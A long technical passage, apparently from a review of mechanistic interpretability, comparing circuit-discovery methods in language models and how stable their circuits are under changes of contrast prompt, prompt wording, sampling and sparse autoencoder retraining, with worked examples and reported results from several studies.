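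Here the average over the dataset replaces the contrast prompt. The researchers explain in the comments that their circuits therefore leave out features that stay the same across the prompts, such as one for "this is Python". The prompts must also come from one template, because the method uses a separate average for each position.

One commenter points out that the method selects features but doesn't find edges between them. The researchers agreed and said that the lines in their diagrams showed only the direction of the architecture. Another commenter objects to skipping layers, because an SAE on the last layer alone could recover nearly all of the model's behaviour but would reveal almost nothing about how the model computed it. The researchers accept that their circuits show which information matters at four points, not where or how the model produces it. This also makes IOI circuits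 large, because every SAE needs a feature for each name that the model carries forward.

The same commenter says that the report overstates its novelty, since earlier work had used learned masks to find circuits of ordinary model components. Another compares the masks to lasso regression, which penalises large coefficients and often keeps only one of several related variables. Lasso can also miss variables that matter in combination but have little effect individually. Someone who reused the code found that it miscalculates the running averages, which adds random noise to the replacement values. They didn't know how much this affected the results.

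### Comparing groups of examples

Researchers can also compare two groups of prompts without measuring any effect on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) uses 250 positive and 250 negative examples for each task. A positive example for IOI is "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to", where the answer is "Sam". The negative version replaces the second "Elon" with "Andrej", so neither Elon nor Sam is clearly correct.

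They trained a small SAE on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads, averaged over token positions. It had 200 features and needed only ten training examples. For each head and prompt, they recorded just the number of the most active feature, which they call a code. Each head's score is

score = (codes found only on positive examples) / (codes found on either kind).

Suppose a head has codes 5, 17 and 40 on the positive examples and 17 and 88 on the negative ones. Two of the four different codes occur only on positive examples, so the score is 0.5. A head with the same codes in both groups scores 0. To study connections, O'Neill and Bui count pairs of codes that occur together in two heads on positive examples but never on negative ones.

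The nodes of these circuits are attention heads, not features. O'Neill and Bui compared their circuits with ones that researchers had already found by hand for three tasks. Their method identified the known components better than three earlier methods, except for edges in a task about Python documentation. It usually took less than 15 seconds. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, it also found heads that make the model less likely to output the correct name, which some other searches had missed.

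The difference in log probability between the correct and incorrect names was slightly larger for their 40-head IOI circuit (3.62) than for the full model (3.55). But they had chosen the cut-off that best matched the known circuit, and a researcher studying a new behaviour would have no known circuit to match.

A larger problem is that a head can respond differently to the two groups without influencing the answer. O'Neill and Bui's circuit had 29 heads, while the known circuit had nine, on a task that asks for a plausible end year after text such as "The war lasted from the year 1824 to the year 18". Some of the extra heads were in late layers, where earlier research had attributed the computation to MLPs, and O'Neill and Bui couldn't say whether these heads did anything useful. In a separate analysis of similar prompts, the SAE's activations separated the centuries almost perfectly but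 the years much less clearly, although the year matters more for the answer.

The negative examples determine what counts as a difference. O'Neill and Bui describe how the negative examples are constructed as another setting that users have to choose, and found that close but corrupted versions of the positive examples worked best. Each corrupted version and its original are nearly a minimal pair, even though the score compares groups. The corrupted versions also had the same number of tokens as the positive examples, so the method avoids less of the work of writing a contrast dataset than it first appears to.

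### Predicting one layer from another

CircuitLasso, from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, doesn't need to intervene in the model or calculate gradients through it. It records feature activations on many prompts and uses lasso regression to predict each later feature from the earlier ones. For two layers, it finds the matrix A that minimises

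‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ Σ|Aᵢⱼ|.

Z₁ and Z₂ hold the activations in the earlier and later layers, averaged over the tokens of each prompt. The first term measures the prediction error. The second penalises the coefficients, so most become zero. Each nonzero coefficient becomes an edge.

The contrast comes from the variation between prompts. Suppose a dataset contains only "The teacher" and "The doctors". A singular-noun feature is active on the first prompt and not the second, but so is a feature for school. Either feature would perfectly predict a later singular-verb feature, so the regression can't show which one the model uses. Adding "The teachers" and "The doctor" would separate them. Without such variety, the circuit can contain connections that exist only in the dataset.

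Yin and colleagues tested the method on InterpBench, a set of small models with known circuits, plus a circuit for IOI. On average, CircuitLasso's graphs had 3.16 missing or extra edges, compared with 2.98 for attribution with integrated gradients. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per task, while attribution took 49. For this test they combined the clean and contrast prompts into one dataset, so the regression used the variation between them without information about which prompts were paired.

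CircuitLasso is about as accurate as integrated gradients, so regression can be a faster substitute for a gradient method on these models, but neither method recovers the known circuits reliably. The 16 synthetic circuits contain 3.3 edges on average. CircuitLasso missed 1.9 of them, more than half, and integrated gradients missed 1.65, about half.

Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. Some paths followed one concept, such as words ending in "-self", through several layers. Others were harder to interpret as computation. One edge led from a layer 8 feature for eating food to a layer 9 feature for hunger, although people are usually hungry before they eat. Another connected hunger in layer 11 with "-self" words in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this correlation spurious and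 suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

Averaging over tokens makes such mistakes more likely, because features that respond to different words in one sentence appear to be active together. The final regression also predicts the linguists' judgement rather than GPT-2's next word, so a feature can help the regression even if GPT-2 doesn't use it when generating text. Yin and colleagues warn against interpreting the coefficients as exact causal effects. But when they later ablated the selected features and edges, their circuits had about the same faithfulness and completeness as those from a method that uses interventions.

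| Method | Data needed | Implicit contrast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits for text clusters | A large collection of ordinary text | Each feature at zero | One cluster can mix several mechanisms |
| Attribution graphs | One prompt, with a transcoder for each MLP layer | Features at zero, and the target word against an average word or a chosen rival | No explanation of why the model attends where it does |
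| Learned masks | Many prompts from one template | Each feature's average at the same position | No edges, and large gaps between the layers |
| Discrete codes | Positive and negative examples of equal length | The group of negative examples | Heads can differ between groups without affecting the answer |
| CircuitLasso | Many varied prompts | Variation between the prompts | Features that occur together can look connected |

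## Testing a circuit by changing the contrast

The choice of contrast can change which circuit a search finds in the same model, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes. To test how much a circuit depends on its contrast, a researcher can repeat the search with a different contrast and compare the circuits.

### How the test works

The test should change only the contrast and keep the clean inputs, model, SAEs, metric, scoring method and thresholds the same, because changing some of these can alter a circuit just as much. For example, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found almost no overlap between GPT-2 small's circuits for two differently worded versions of the same agreement task. Li and Subramani scored attention heads and MLP layers with two methods on the same prompts, and on average 23 percent of the components found by either method were found by both.

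Researchers more often vary the clean prompts and keep the type of contrast fixed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses six versions of the IOI task but builds all their contrast prompts from the same pattern.

The usual measure of similarity is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two circuits share divided by the number found in either:

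J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

In the invented four-feature model, the contrast "The teachers" gave a circuit of f₁ and f₄, "The doctor" gave f₂ alone, and zeros gave f₁, f₂ and f₃. The circuits from the two prompts share no features, so their overlap is 0. The circuits from "The teachers" and from zeros share f₁, one of the four features found in either, so their overlap is 1/4. Researchers can calculate the overlap of edges in the same way.

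Jaccard overlap is low whenever two circuits differ greatly in size, even if the larger one contains all of the smaller. Recall, the share of one circuit's items that the other also contains, shows this containment. The circuit from zeros contains all of the circuit from "The doctor", so recall is 1 in that direction and only a third in the other.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for edges between whole components in a small Llama model, replacing activations either with values from contrast prompts or with averages. When the model had to predict a plausible end year for a war, the two searches kept 16 and 28 edges. Their Jaccard overlap was 0.571, or 16/28, so the larger circuit must contain all of the smaller one. For subject-verb agreement, the circuits had 25 and 24 edges and shared 24. For IOI, contrast prompts gave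 seven edges and averages for each position gave six, but the two circuits shared only two. The agreement and IOI results are weak evidence about the model, though, because the circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on 69 to 82 percent of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues also varied the strength of a contrast by adding nine levels of random noise to GPT-2 small's token embeddings. Different components became important as the noise increased. They recommend testing a range of contrasts instead of a single one.

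Overlap doesn't show whether the nodes that differ matter. To find out, a researcher can calculate each circuit's faithfulness with replacement values from the other contrast. The four-feature model gives these scores on "The teacher":

| Contrast used to find the circuit | Circuit | Tested with "The teachers" | Tested with "The doctor" | Tested with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The teachers" | f₁, f₄ | 1.00 | 0 | 2.86 |
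| "The doctor" | f₂ | 0 | 1.00 | −0.43 |
| Zeros | f₁, f₂, f₃ | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The circuit from each prompt is useless on the other prompt's test. The circuit from zeros includes the school feature f₂, so it passes the test with "The doctor", but it lacks the plural-noun feature and does worse with "The teachers". When tested with zeros, f₂ alone scores negative because it pushes towards "are" while the full model favours "is".

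Two circuits may agree mainly on features that don't determine the answer, so a researcher can also intervene on both and compare the effects on the model's behaviour. When Li and Subramani built feature circuits for individual IOI prompts in Gemma-2-2B, 256 features appeared in at least half of the circuits. Setting all 256 to zero left the model's accuracy at 100 percent. Setting the top-scoring tenth of each prompt's own features to zero, a larger set, made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence pattern and that the features that select the name differ between prompts.

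If a node disappears under a new contrast, its values on the new pair of prompts can help explain why. If the values are the same, as for f₁ with "The doctor", the node could not have entered the circuit. If they differ but the node's score fell below the threshold, the node probably has little influence on that comparison.

The test also needs a baseline, since circuits change even when a researcher only resamples the prompts. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.56 after resampling, so an overlap of 0.5 after changing the contrast would be weak evidence that the contrast mattered.

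### Circuits for toxicity and sycophancy

*CircuitSteer* includes a contrast test on SAE features. The method steers a model, or changes its behaviour, by adding vectors to the residual stream while the model runs. It uses circuits to choose the vectors, and is meant to make models less toxic and less sycophantic.

The Gemma-2-2B experiment used SAEs with about 16,000 features each at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24. An edge joins a feature in one of these layers to a feature in the next, so it spans six layers of the model. The edge is present on a prompt if both features have an activation above 1.5 and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. The cosine threshold is loose, since directions 84 degrees apart meet it, but it excludes most unrelated pairs because two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

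The search then compares target prompts, which are examples of the behaviour, with contrast prompts:

edge score = (share of target prompts with the edge) − (share of contrast prompts with the edge).

An edge present on 40 percent of toxic prompts and 10 percent of harmless ones scores 0.30. The search discards edges that score 0.05 or less and keeps the 30 highest-scoring edges out of about 800 million possible ones.

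At each layer, the researchers average the directions of all the features in the circuit to get a steering vector. They add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream, usually a negative one to weaken the behaviour. For toxicity, they measure how much steering lowers the toxicity score that a separate classifier gives to the model's text. For sycophancy, they measure how much it lowers the probability of the multiple-choice answer that agrees with the user. They also measure perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is, and divide the steered text's value by that of unsteered text. A ratio of 1 means no change, and they reject steering strengths that raise it above 1.5.

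The contrast test kept the target prompts and all the search settings fixed and replaced the original contrast prompts with three alternatives: a fresh sample from the same source, text from Wikipedia (WikiText), and text from general web pages (OpenWebText). A fifth condition, the "resplit", randomly redrew both the target and the contrast prompts, so it changed more than the contrast. The resplit results are averages over two random seeds. The first table gives the results for toxicity, with overlaps and cosines measured against the original circuit.

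| Contrast prompts | Edge overlap | Node overlap | Cosine of steering vectors | Fall in toxicity | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 1.166 |
| Same source | 0.818 | 0.798 | 0.944 | 0.191 | 1.074 |
| WikiText | 0.364 | 0.526 | 0.646 | 0.170 | 1.339 |
| OpenWebText | 0.071 | 0.167 | 0.601 | 0.118 | 1.128 |
| Resplit | 0.429 | 0.462 | 0.827 | 0.175 | 1.095 |

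Each circuit has 30 edges, so the overlaps for the three alternative contrasts correspond to 27, 16 and 4 shared edges. WikiText's overlap is only slightly below the resplit's, so much of the change there could be ordinary variation between samples. OpenWebText's overlap is far lower, and a researcher who published the graph of edges would have presented an almost entirely different circuit after switching to it.

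Steering with that circuit still reduced toxicity, by 0.118 instead of 0.167. The difference may be due to chance, because the researchers tested on only 50 toxic prompts. In their main experiment, the confidence interval for an estimated fall of 0.113 extended down to 0.050.

Averaging helps explain how the steering vector can stay similar when the edges change. Suppose every feature related to toxicity in a layer has a cosine of 0.5 with one shared direction, and the remaining parts are unrelated. Any two of these features have a cosine of 0.25. But the average of ten of them has a cosine of 0.77 with the average of ten others, because averaging shrinks the unrelated parts and keeps the shared part. Two circuits with no features in common could therefore steer the model in similar directions.

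The lasting effect is also weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it may seem. In a separate experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers replaced the trained SAEs with random projections, and steering still lowered toxicity by 0.062, compared with 0.075 for the full method. So a circuit doesn't need meaningful features to reduce toxicity in this model. (In Llama 3.1 8B, the random version produced no usable result.)

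The results for sycophancy are very different:

| Contrast prompts | Edge overlap | Node overlap | Cosine of steering vectors | Fall in sycophancy | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.070 | 1.049 |
| Same source | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.446 | 0.014 | 0.977 |
| WikiText | 0.000 | 0.071 | 0.333 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenWebText | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
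| Resplit | 0.224 | 0.273 | 0.767 | 0.073 | 1.065 |

With WikiText or OpenWebText as the contrast, the search found none of the original edges. The small node overlaps show that it did return some features, but steering with them had no effect. A perplexity of exactly 1.000 suggests that the best steering strength was zero.

The researchers attribute this to the difference in format between the target prompts and the Wikipedia text. In the target prompts, a user gives their name, job and opinion and then asks a multiple-choice question. An edge between two features for multiple-choice options might appear on every target prompt and no Wikipedia text, for a score of 1. An edge that reflects agreement with the user might appear on 60 percent of the target prompts and 5 percent of the Wikipedia text, for a score of 0.55. If there are more than 30 format edges, they fill the whole circuit. Contrast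 prompts with the same format would give these edges a score near zero. Toxic and harmless web prompts don't differ in format this way, so using unrelated text as the contrast does less damage there.

But a matching format isn't always enough. The fresh sample from the same source kept 10 of the 30 edges, and the effect fell from 0.070 to 0.014. The researchers treat any effect below 0.02 as noise, so steering may not have worked at all. The resplit shared about as many edges with the original circuit, but its effect was 0.073. The cosine of the steering vectors matched this difference in effect better than the number of shared edges did here, at 0.446 for the fresh sample and 0.767 for the resplit. The researchers don't explain why the fresh sample failed, and with only one such sample it's hard to know how often this would happen.

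These experiments are also limited as a test of feature circuits because the edge scores measure how often features are active together, not how much one affects another or the output. The researchers say that their criteria only approximate causal influence. They ran the contrast test on one model and repeated only the resplit with a second seed. They also chose the best steering strength separately for each contrast, which can compensate for a weaker vector.

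### Circuits for repeats in proteins

Changing the contrast had a smaller effect in *Induction Meets Biology*, which studies language models trained on proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which the model receives as a sequence of letters. In the task, one segment of the sequence appears twice, either identically or with some substitutions. The researchers mask a letter in one copy, and the model can predict it from the other.

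All the contrasts corrupt the copy without the masked letter and leave the rest of the sequence alone. The researchers compared circuits from four of them in ESM-3, a model with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Contrast | Change to the other copy |
|---|---|
| Similar substitutes | Each amino acid becomes the one most likely to replace it in evolution |
| Dissimilar substitutes | Half of the amino acids become the ones least likely to replace them |
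| Shuffling | The same amino acids appear in a random order |
| Masking | A mask token replaces each amino acid |

Each contrast made the model much worse at predicting the masked letter. Corrupting a segment at the same distance on the other side of the masked copy hurt its predictions much less, so the model relies on the repeat.

The nodes were attention heads and whole MLP layers. The researchers scored them with integrated gradients, using the log probability of the correct amino acid as the metric. They then looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of 85 percent, taking the replacement values from the same contrast. They repeated the process five times on different samples of proteins.

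Similar substitutes gave the smallest circuits, although dissimilar ones gave circuits about as small for exact repeats. The larger circuits from the other contrasts contained most of the components in the smallest one, especially for inexact repeats. The four-feature example shows the same pattern if the contrast to "The teacher" is "The doctors" instead of "The teachers". The school feature then changes as well as the number, and the circuit becomes f₁, f₂ and f₄, which includes the whole circuit from "The teachers" and one more feature.

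The researchers also tested each circuit with replacement values from the other contrasts. They divided each score by the score of the circuit found with the contrast used in that test, and the results were similar across contrasts. Even the small circuits did well when tested with contrasts that had produced larger circuits. The larger circuits therefore probably included some unnecessary components because their contrasts ranked components less accurately. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the contrast mainly affects a circuit's size.

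Part of the overlap comes from using such large nodes. A typical circuit for inexact repeats had 158 of ESM-3's 1,152 attention heads and nearly all of its MLP layers (46). Two circuits with the same MLP layers and 158 heads chosen at random would share about 22 heads, so each would contain a third of the other's nodes. The clean inputs may also have differed slightly between contrasts, because the researchers kept only sequences on which the contrast changed the model's prediction.

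They therefore also compared individual neurons, which is a harder test. They first found the important neurons for inexact repeats with similar substitutes, then repeated the search with shuffling and recovered 83 percent of them. The original set contained only 1.7 percent of the model's neurons, so chance can't explain the overlap. However, the researchers generally analyzed only neurons that appeared in at least four of five repeated searches, which were 3,394 of the 9,461 found in at least one. The 83 percent likely refers to this stable group, in which case the figure for all the neurons in a single circuit would probably be lower.

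The original contrast might have favoured neurons that respond to groups of similar amino acids, because the same table of evolutionary substitutions supplied both the contrast and some of the groups used to label neurons. Shuffling recovered 73.5 percent of the neurons with biological labels, so most of them don't depend on the choice of contrast. However, the lower rate is consistent with the original contrast having favoured some of them.

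### Why the two studies differ

The four protein contrasts all remove the same information: which amino acid in the other copy lines up with the masked one. The model needs that information to answer, so components that carry it should score highly with any of these contrasts. But in *CircuitSteer*, replacing a harmless prompt or a multiple-choice question with a Wikipedia article changes which differences the search can find. In the four-feature model, switching between the protein contrasts is like replacing "The teachers" with "The doctors", which keeps the change of number, while the switch in *CircuitSteer* is like replacing it with "The doctor", which removes that change.

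The methods differ too. The protein researchers estimated each component's effect on the correct answer, so a component that only responded to the corruption would get a low score. In *CircuitSteer*, an edge can score highly without affecting the model's output. The protein researchers also chose from about 1,200 components and included as many as they needed to reach 85 percent faithfulness. *CircuitSteer* keeps only 30 of hundreds of millions of possible edges, so small changes in the scores can replace much of the circuit.

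The two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show whether feature circuits are inherently more sensitive to the contrast than circuits of larger components. The most useful test would change the contrast for SAE circuits scored with gradients, like those Marks and colleagues build, but nobody appears to have published one.

Li and Subramani scored SAE features in Gemma-2-2B with integrated gradients on six tasks, but they used only one type of contrast for each task, and the type varied between tasks. For addition, the contrast was another problem chosen at random, which can change both addends and the answer. For multiple-choice questions, it was the same question with the options in a different order. Some of the differences between their circuits may therefore come from the contrasts rather than the tasks, and their experiments can't separate the two.

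The agreement circuits in Pythia-70M would be a good place to start. For the clean input "The girl that the teacher sees", the usual contrast is "The girls that the teacher sees". A researcher could also use "The boys that the teacher sees", which changes both the noun and its number, and "The boy that the teacher sees", which changes only the noun. The metric would still compare "has" with "have". If the published account is right, the features that detect the subject's number and carry it to the verb should appear in the circuit with both plural contrasts but not with "The boy". Some early features would probably differ between the two plural contrasts because they respond to particular words.

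The amount of computation would be manageable, but all four prompts have a relative clause in the same place, so features that mark its beginning and end may have the same values in all of them. Even perfect agreement between the two plural contrasts wouldn't show that the circuit includes every such feature the model needs. Testing that would require replacing feature values with zeros or with averages from more varied text, or using a contrast without a relative clause.

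## Resampled prompts, reworded prompts and retrained dictionaries

If two contrasts give circuits with an overlap of 0.5, the difference between the circuits may not be due to the contrasts. Resampling the prompts, rewording them, or retraining the SAE from a different random seed might change the circuit just as much, even with the same contrast.

### Resampling the prompts

A circuit search averages each node's or edge's effect over a sample of prompts, and the effect can vary a lot from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects for edges between whole components (attention heads and MLP layers). The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects with gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

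Averaging reduces this noise, but an edge near the threshold can still be included with one sample of prompts and excluded with another. Suppose an edge has a mean effect of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.11, and the threshold is 0.1. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.011, so the average falls below the threshold in about 18 percent of samples. Two samples give different results for the edge 30 percent of the time. An edge with a mean and standard deviation of 0.2 would almost never fall below the threshold. A circuit with many borderline edges can therefore change considerably from sample to sample while its strongest edges remain.

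To measure this for whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues built 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, then repeated the search on each. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on agreement, IOI and predicting a war's end year. The average overlap of 0.56 mentioned earlier comes from these bootstrap datasets. Overlap averaged 0.79 for new datasets from the same prompt generators and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

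The bootstrap gave the lowest overlap, which is odd because, in theory, two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new samples of the same size. The gap may come from a difference in the set-up, such as the number of prompts. The paraphrasing result leaves out agreement because the researchers considered those prompts too simple to paraphrase.

On average, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44 percent of prompts, compared with 30 percent for the new datasets and 15 percent for the paraphrases. Some of the instability may therefore come from circuits that explained the behaviour poorly. Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2, while instruction tuning made little difference.

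### Conductance

A better scoring method can remove some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes replacing integrated gradients with conductance when scoring edges between whole components. Both methods change the model's input from the contrast prompt to the clean prompt in n equal steps. Let aₖ be the activation on an edge after k steps and sₖ the slope of the metric with respect to that activation. The scores are

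integrated gradients = (aₙ − a₀) × (s₀ + s₁ + … + sₙ₋₁) / n

conductance = (a₁ − a₀)s₀ + (a₂ − a₁)s₁ + … + (aₙ − aₙ₋₁)sₙ₋₁.

Integrated gradients weights every slope equally. But when the input changes in equal steps, an activation deeper in the model may barely change in one step and change a lot in the next. Conductance weights each slope by how much the activation changes in that step. The next table, adapted from a proof in the same study, shows the change times the slope for two edges in three steps.

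| Edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Exact effect | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 1 | 3 × 0 | 1 × 1 | 2 | 3.33 | 2 |
| B | 3 × ⅓ | 3 × ⅓ | 3 × ⅓ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the change in edge A happens while the metric isn't responding to it. Integrated gradients don't account for this, so they rank A above B even though B has the larger effect. The study proves that conductance always ranks edges correctly when the metric is a sum of separate contributions, but the proof doesn't cover networks where the contributions interact.

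To test conductance, the researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task, repeated the search on each sample and compared the six pairs of circuits. They did this for agreement, IOI and the year task in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits found with conductance overlapped about as much as those found with integrated gradients, or more, but they weren't consistently more faithful.

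However, the change wouldn't affect the feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, who move the features, not the model's input, in equal steps. Each feature therefore changes by the same amount at every step in the conductance formula, and the two formulas give the same score.

### Changing the sentence structure

Researchers also use the same study to argue that a task may have no single circuit. The study found a circuit of whole components in GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 agreement prompts with various sentence structures. The structures fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

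Two of the prompts suggest a possible reason. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the subject comes several words before the missing verb, so attention has to carry its number forward. In "The teachers the parent" (as in "The teachers the parent likes"), the subject of the missing verb is the last word, so its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. The circuits for these two prompts had an overlap of only 0.13. When the researchers ran the second prompt with the first prompt's circuit, the model favoured the wrong verb form, although the reverse worked fairly well.

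Gabriel Franco and colleagues studied IOI with a different search method in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). They found that prompts fall into families whose members have similar circuits, and they recommend describing one circuit per family instead of one for the whole task.

Training a model to have few nonzero weights doesn't seem to merge such circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tested this on models trained to write Python code. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the average overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on one task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on another. But the overlap between different tasks also rose, so the sparser models may have been reusing more of the same components across tasks.

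### Changing only the instructions

Smaller changes in wording have smaller effects. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied models that grade text on a scale from 1 to 5. The models rated how grammatical a sentence was, how similar two sentences were in meaning, or how well one sentence followed from another. The circuits again consisted of attention heads and MLP layers.

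The researchers reworded the prompts in two ways. One version changed only the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". The other also renamed the labels in the prompt, such as "Premise:" to "Statement A:".

For comparison, they measured how much circuits vary between samples. They randomly split the original prompt pairs in half, found a circuit using each half, and calculated the overlap, repeating this ten times. The table gives the percentage overlap between circuits made of the 100 highest-scoring edges.

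| Model and task | Two halves of the original data | Reworded instruction | Renamed labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6 | 67.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 61.7 | 74.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9 | 56.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 64.8 | 53.6 | 43.1 |

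Rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as using the other half of the data, with average overlaps of 62 and 65 percent respectively. Renaming the labels lowered the average overlap to 42 percent. Random circuits of the same size overlapped by less than 7 percent. The components changed less than the edges between them. Circuits from reworded instructions shared 58 to 83 percent of their components with the originals.

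Feldhus and colleagues treat the overlap between circuits from two halves of the dataset as a practical ceiling, but a reworded prompt can exceed it. With 200 edges, rewording the inference instruction for Qwen2.5-7B gave an overlap of 74.9 percent, against a ceiling of 65 to 70 percent and a random level below 5 percent. The two halves contain different sentences, and fewer of them. The reworded prompts contain the same sentences as the originals, so the circuits being compared share much of their sampling noise. This makes rewording look more harmless than it would if the sentences also changed.

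The results for halves also suggest that circuits in larger models aren't always less stable. On the inference task, overlap fell from 64.8 percent in Gemma-3-12B to 30.7 percent in Gemma-3-27B, but rose from 61.7 to 67.7 percent between the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that Gemma-3-27B has several equivalent routes for the same computation, and that the highest-ranked route depends on the sample.

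### Rewording and SAE features

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested individual SAE features on IOI in GPT-2 small. The SAE had 1,024 features and was trained on last-token activations from a late layer, taken from 2,000 IOI prompts. Munigety picked ten features that each responded mainly when one particular name, such as "Mary", was the correct answer, and measured how much removing a feature weakened the model's preference for that name over the other one.

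| Prompts | Average fall in the preference |
|---|---|
| Original sentence pattern | 0.89 |
| New places and objects | 0.79 |
| New sentence pattern | 0.42 |

The prompt pattern was changed from "When … went to the …, … gave a … to" to "After … arrived at the …, it was … who handed a … to". The features were almost as active as before, but removing them had less than half the effect. The effect of removing the "Sid" feature fell from 0.85 to 0.08, while the effect for "Mary" fell only from 0.92 to 0.74. With a threshold of 0.5, the circuit for the original pattern would include both features, but the circuit for the new one would include only "Mary".

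The attention heads changed much less. Restoring the output of the most important name-copying head recovered 102 percent of the preference in the original pattern and 96 percent in the new one. This may be because a head's output contains many features. If the new pattern moves some of the information about the name from one feature to another, the head's total effect can stay the same while the first feature's effect shrinks.

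These results may exaggerate how fragile features usually are, because this small SAE was trained only on the original sentence pattern. The training data for SAEs trained on general text includes many more ways to express the same thing. On eight names that weren't in the training prompts, three other features replaced the ten as the most active.

### Why the results differ

The studies use "rewording" for very different changes. Feldhus and colleagues left the sentences that the model had to judge unchanged, whereas the agreement templates varied the subject's position and its distance from the verb. A model may need different edges for those structures even if a person would call them the same task. Munigety's two IOI patterns both require the model to copy a name from earlier in the sentence, which may be why the same heads remained important.

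Another difference is that the agreement study compared circuits for single prompts, while Feldhus and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts, which hides some of the variation. But noise in single prompts can't fully explain the near-zero overlap, because circuits within each group of templates did agree.

A test of the contrast should therefore keep the sentence pattern fixed. If a researcher contrasts "The girl that the teacher sees" with "The girls near the teacher", both the subject's number and the sentence structure change, and the researcher can't tell from the overlap which change mattered.

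### Retraining the dictionary

Feature circuits also vary with the SAE used to build them. SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to partly different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations from an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, in the same order, and changed only the starting weights.

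Feature numbers are arbitrary. Feature 1,817 in one of these SAEs and feature 66 in the other both respond to adverbs such as "often". Calculating the overlap of two circuits from different SAEs therefore requires matching their features first.

Paulo and Belrose paired every feature with one in the other SAE to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the directions that detect features and the directions that rebuild the activation. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42 percent of their 32,768 features, while two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. Unshared features could still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

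The type of SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 in their main experiment. They called a feature stable if a match appeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 percent. They then compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 features:

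| How the SAE limits active features | Active features per token | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activations | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| Learned cut-offs | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| Fixed number (TopK) | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

Marks and colleagues used SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty for Pythia-70M and SAEs with learned cut-offs for Gemma-2-2B, so their features may be more stable than those of TopK SAEs. But Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had lower overlap, and the Pythia-70M dictionaries are twice as large as theirs. The share of stable features also fell from 81 to 76 percent when the number of active features in the SAEs with a penalty rose from 62 to 91.

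This effect was large in TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs for each number of active features per token. The share of the dictionary that was stable across all three was 64 percent with 64 active features, 56 percent with 128 and 3 percent with 256. With 256, most features were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16 percent were stable. Matched features usually responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at the two lower settings, so the cosine rule seems to find real counterparts.

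A simple calculation shows what this could mean for circuits. Suppose two circuits are the same size, and a share s of the features in each has a match in the other. Their overlap is

J = s / (2 − s).

If s is 0.64, the overlap is 0.47, and if s is 0.30, it is 0.18. The overlap would be this low even if the prompts, the contrast and the scoring method were identical.

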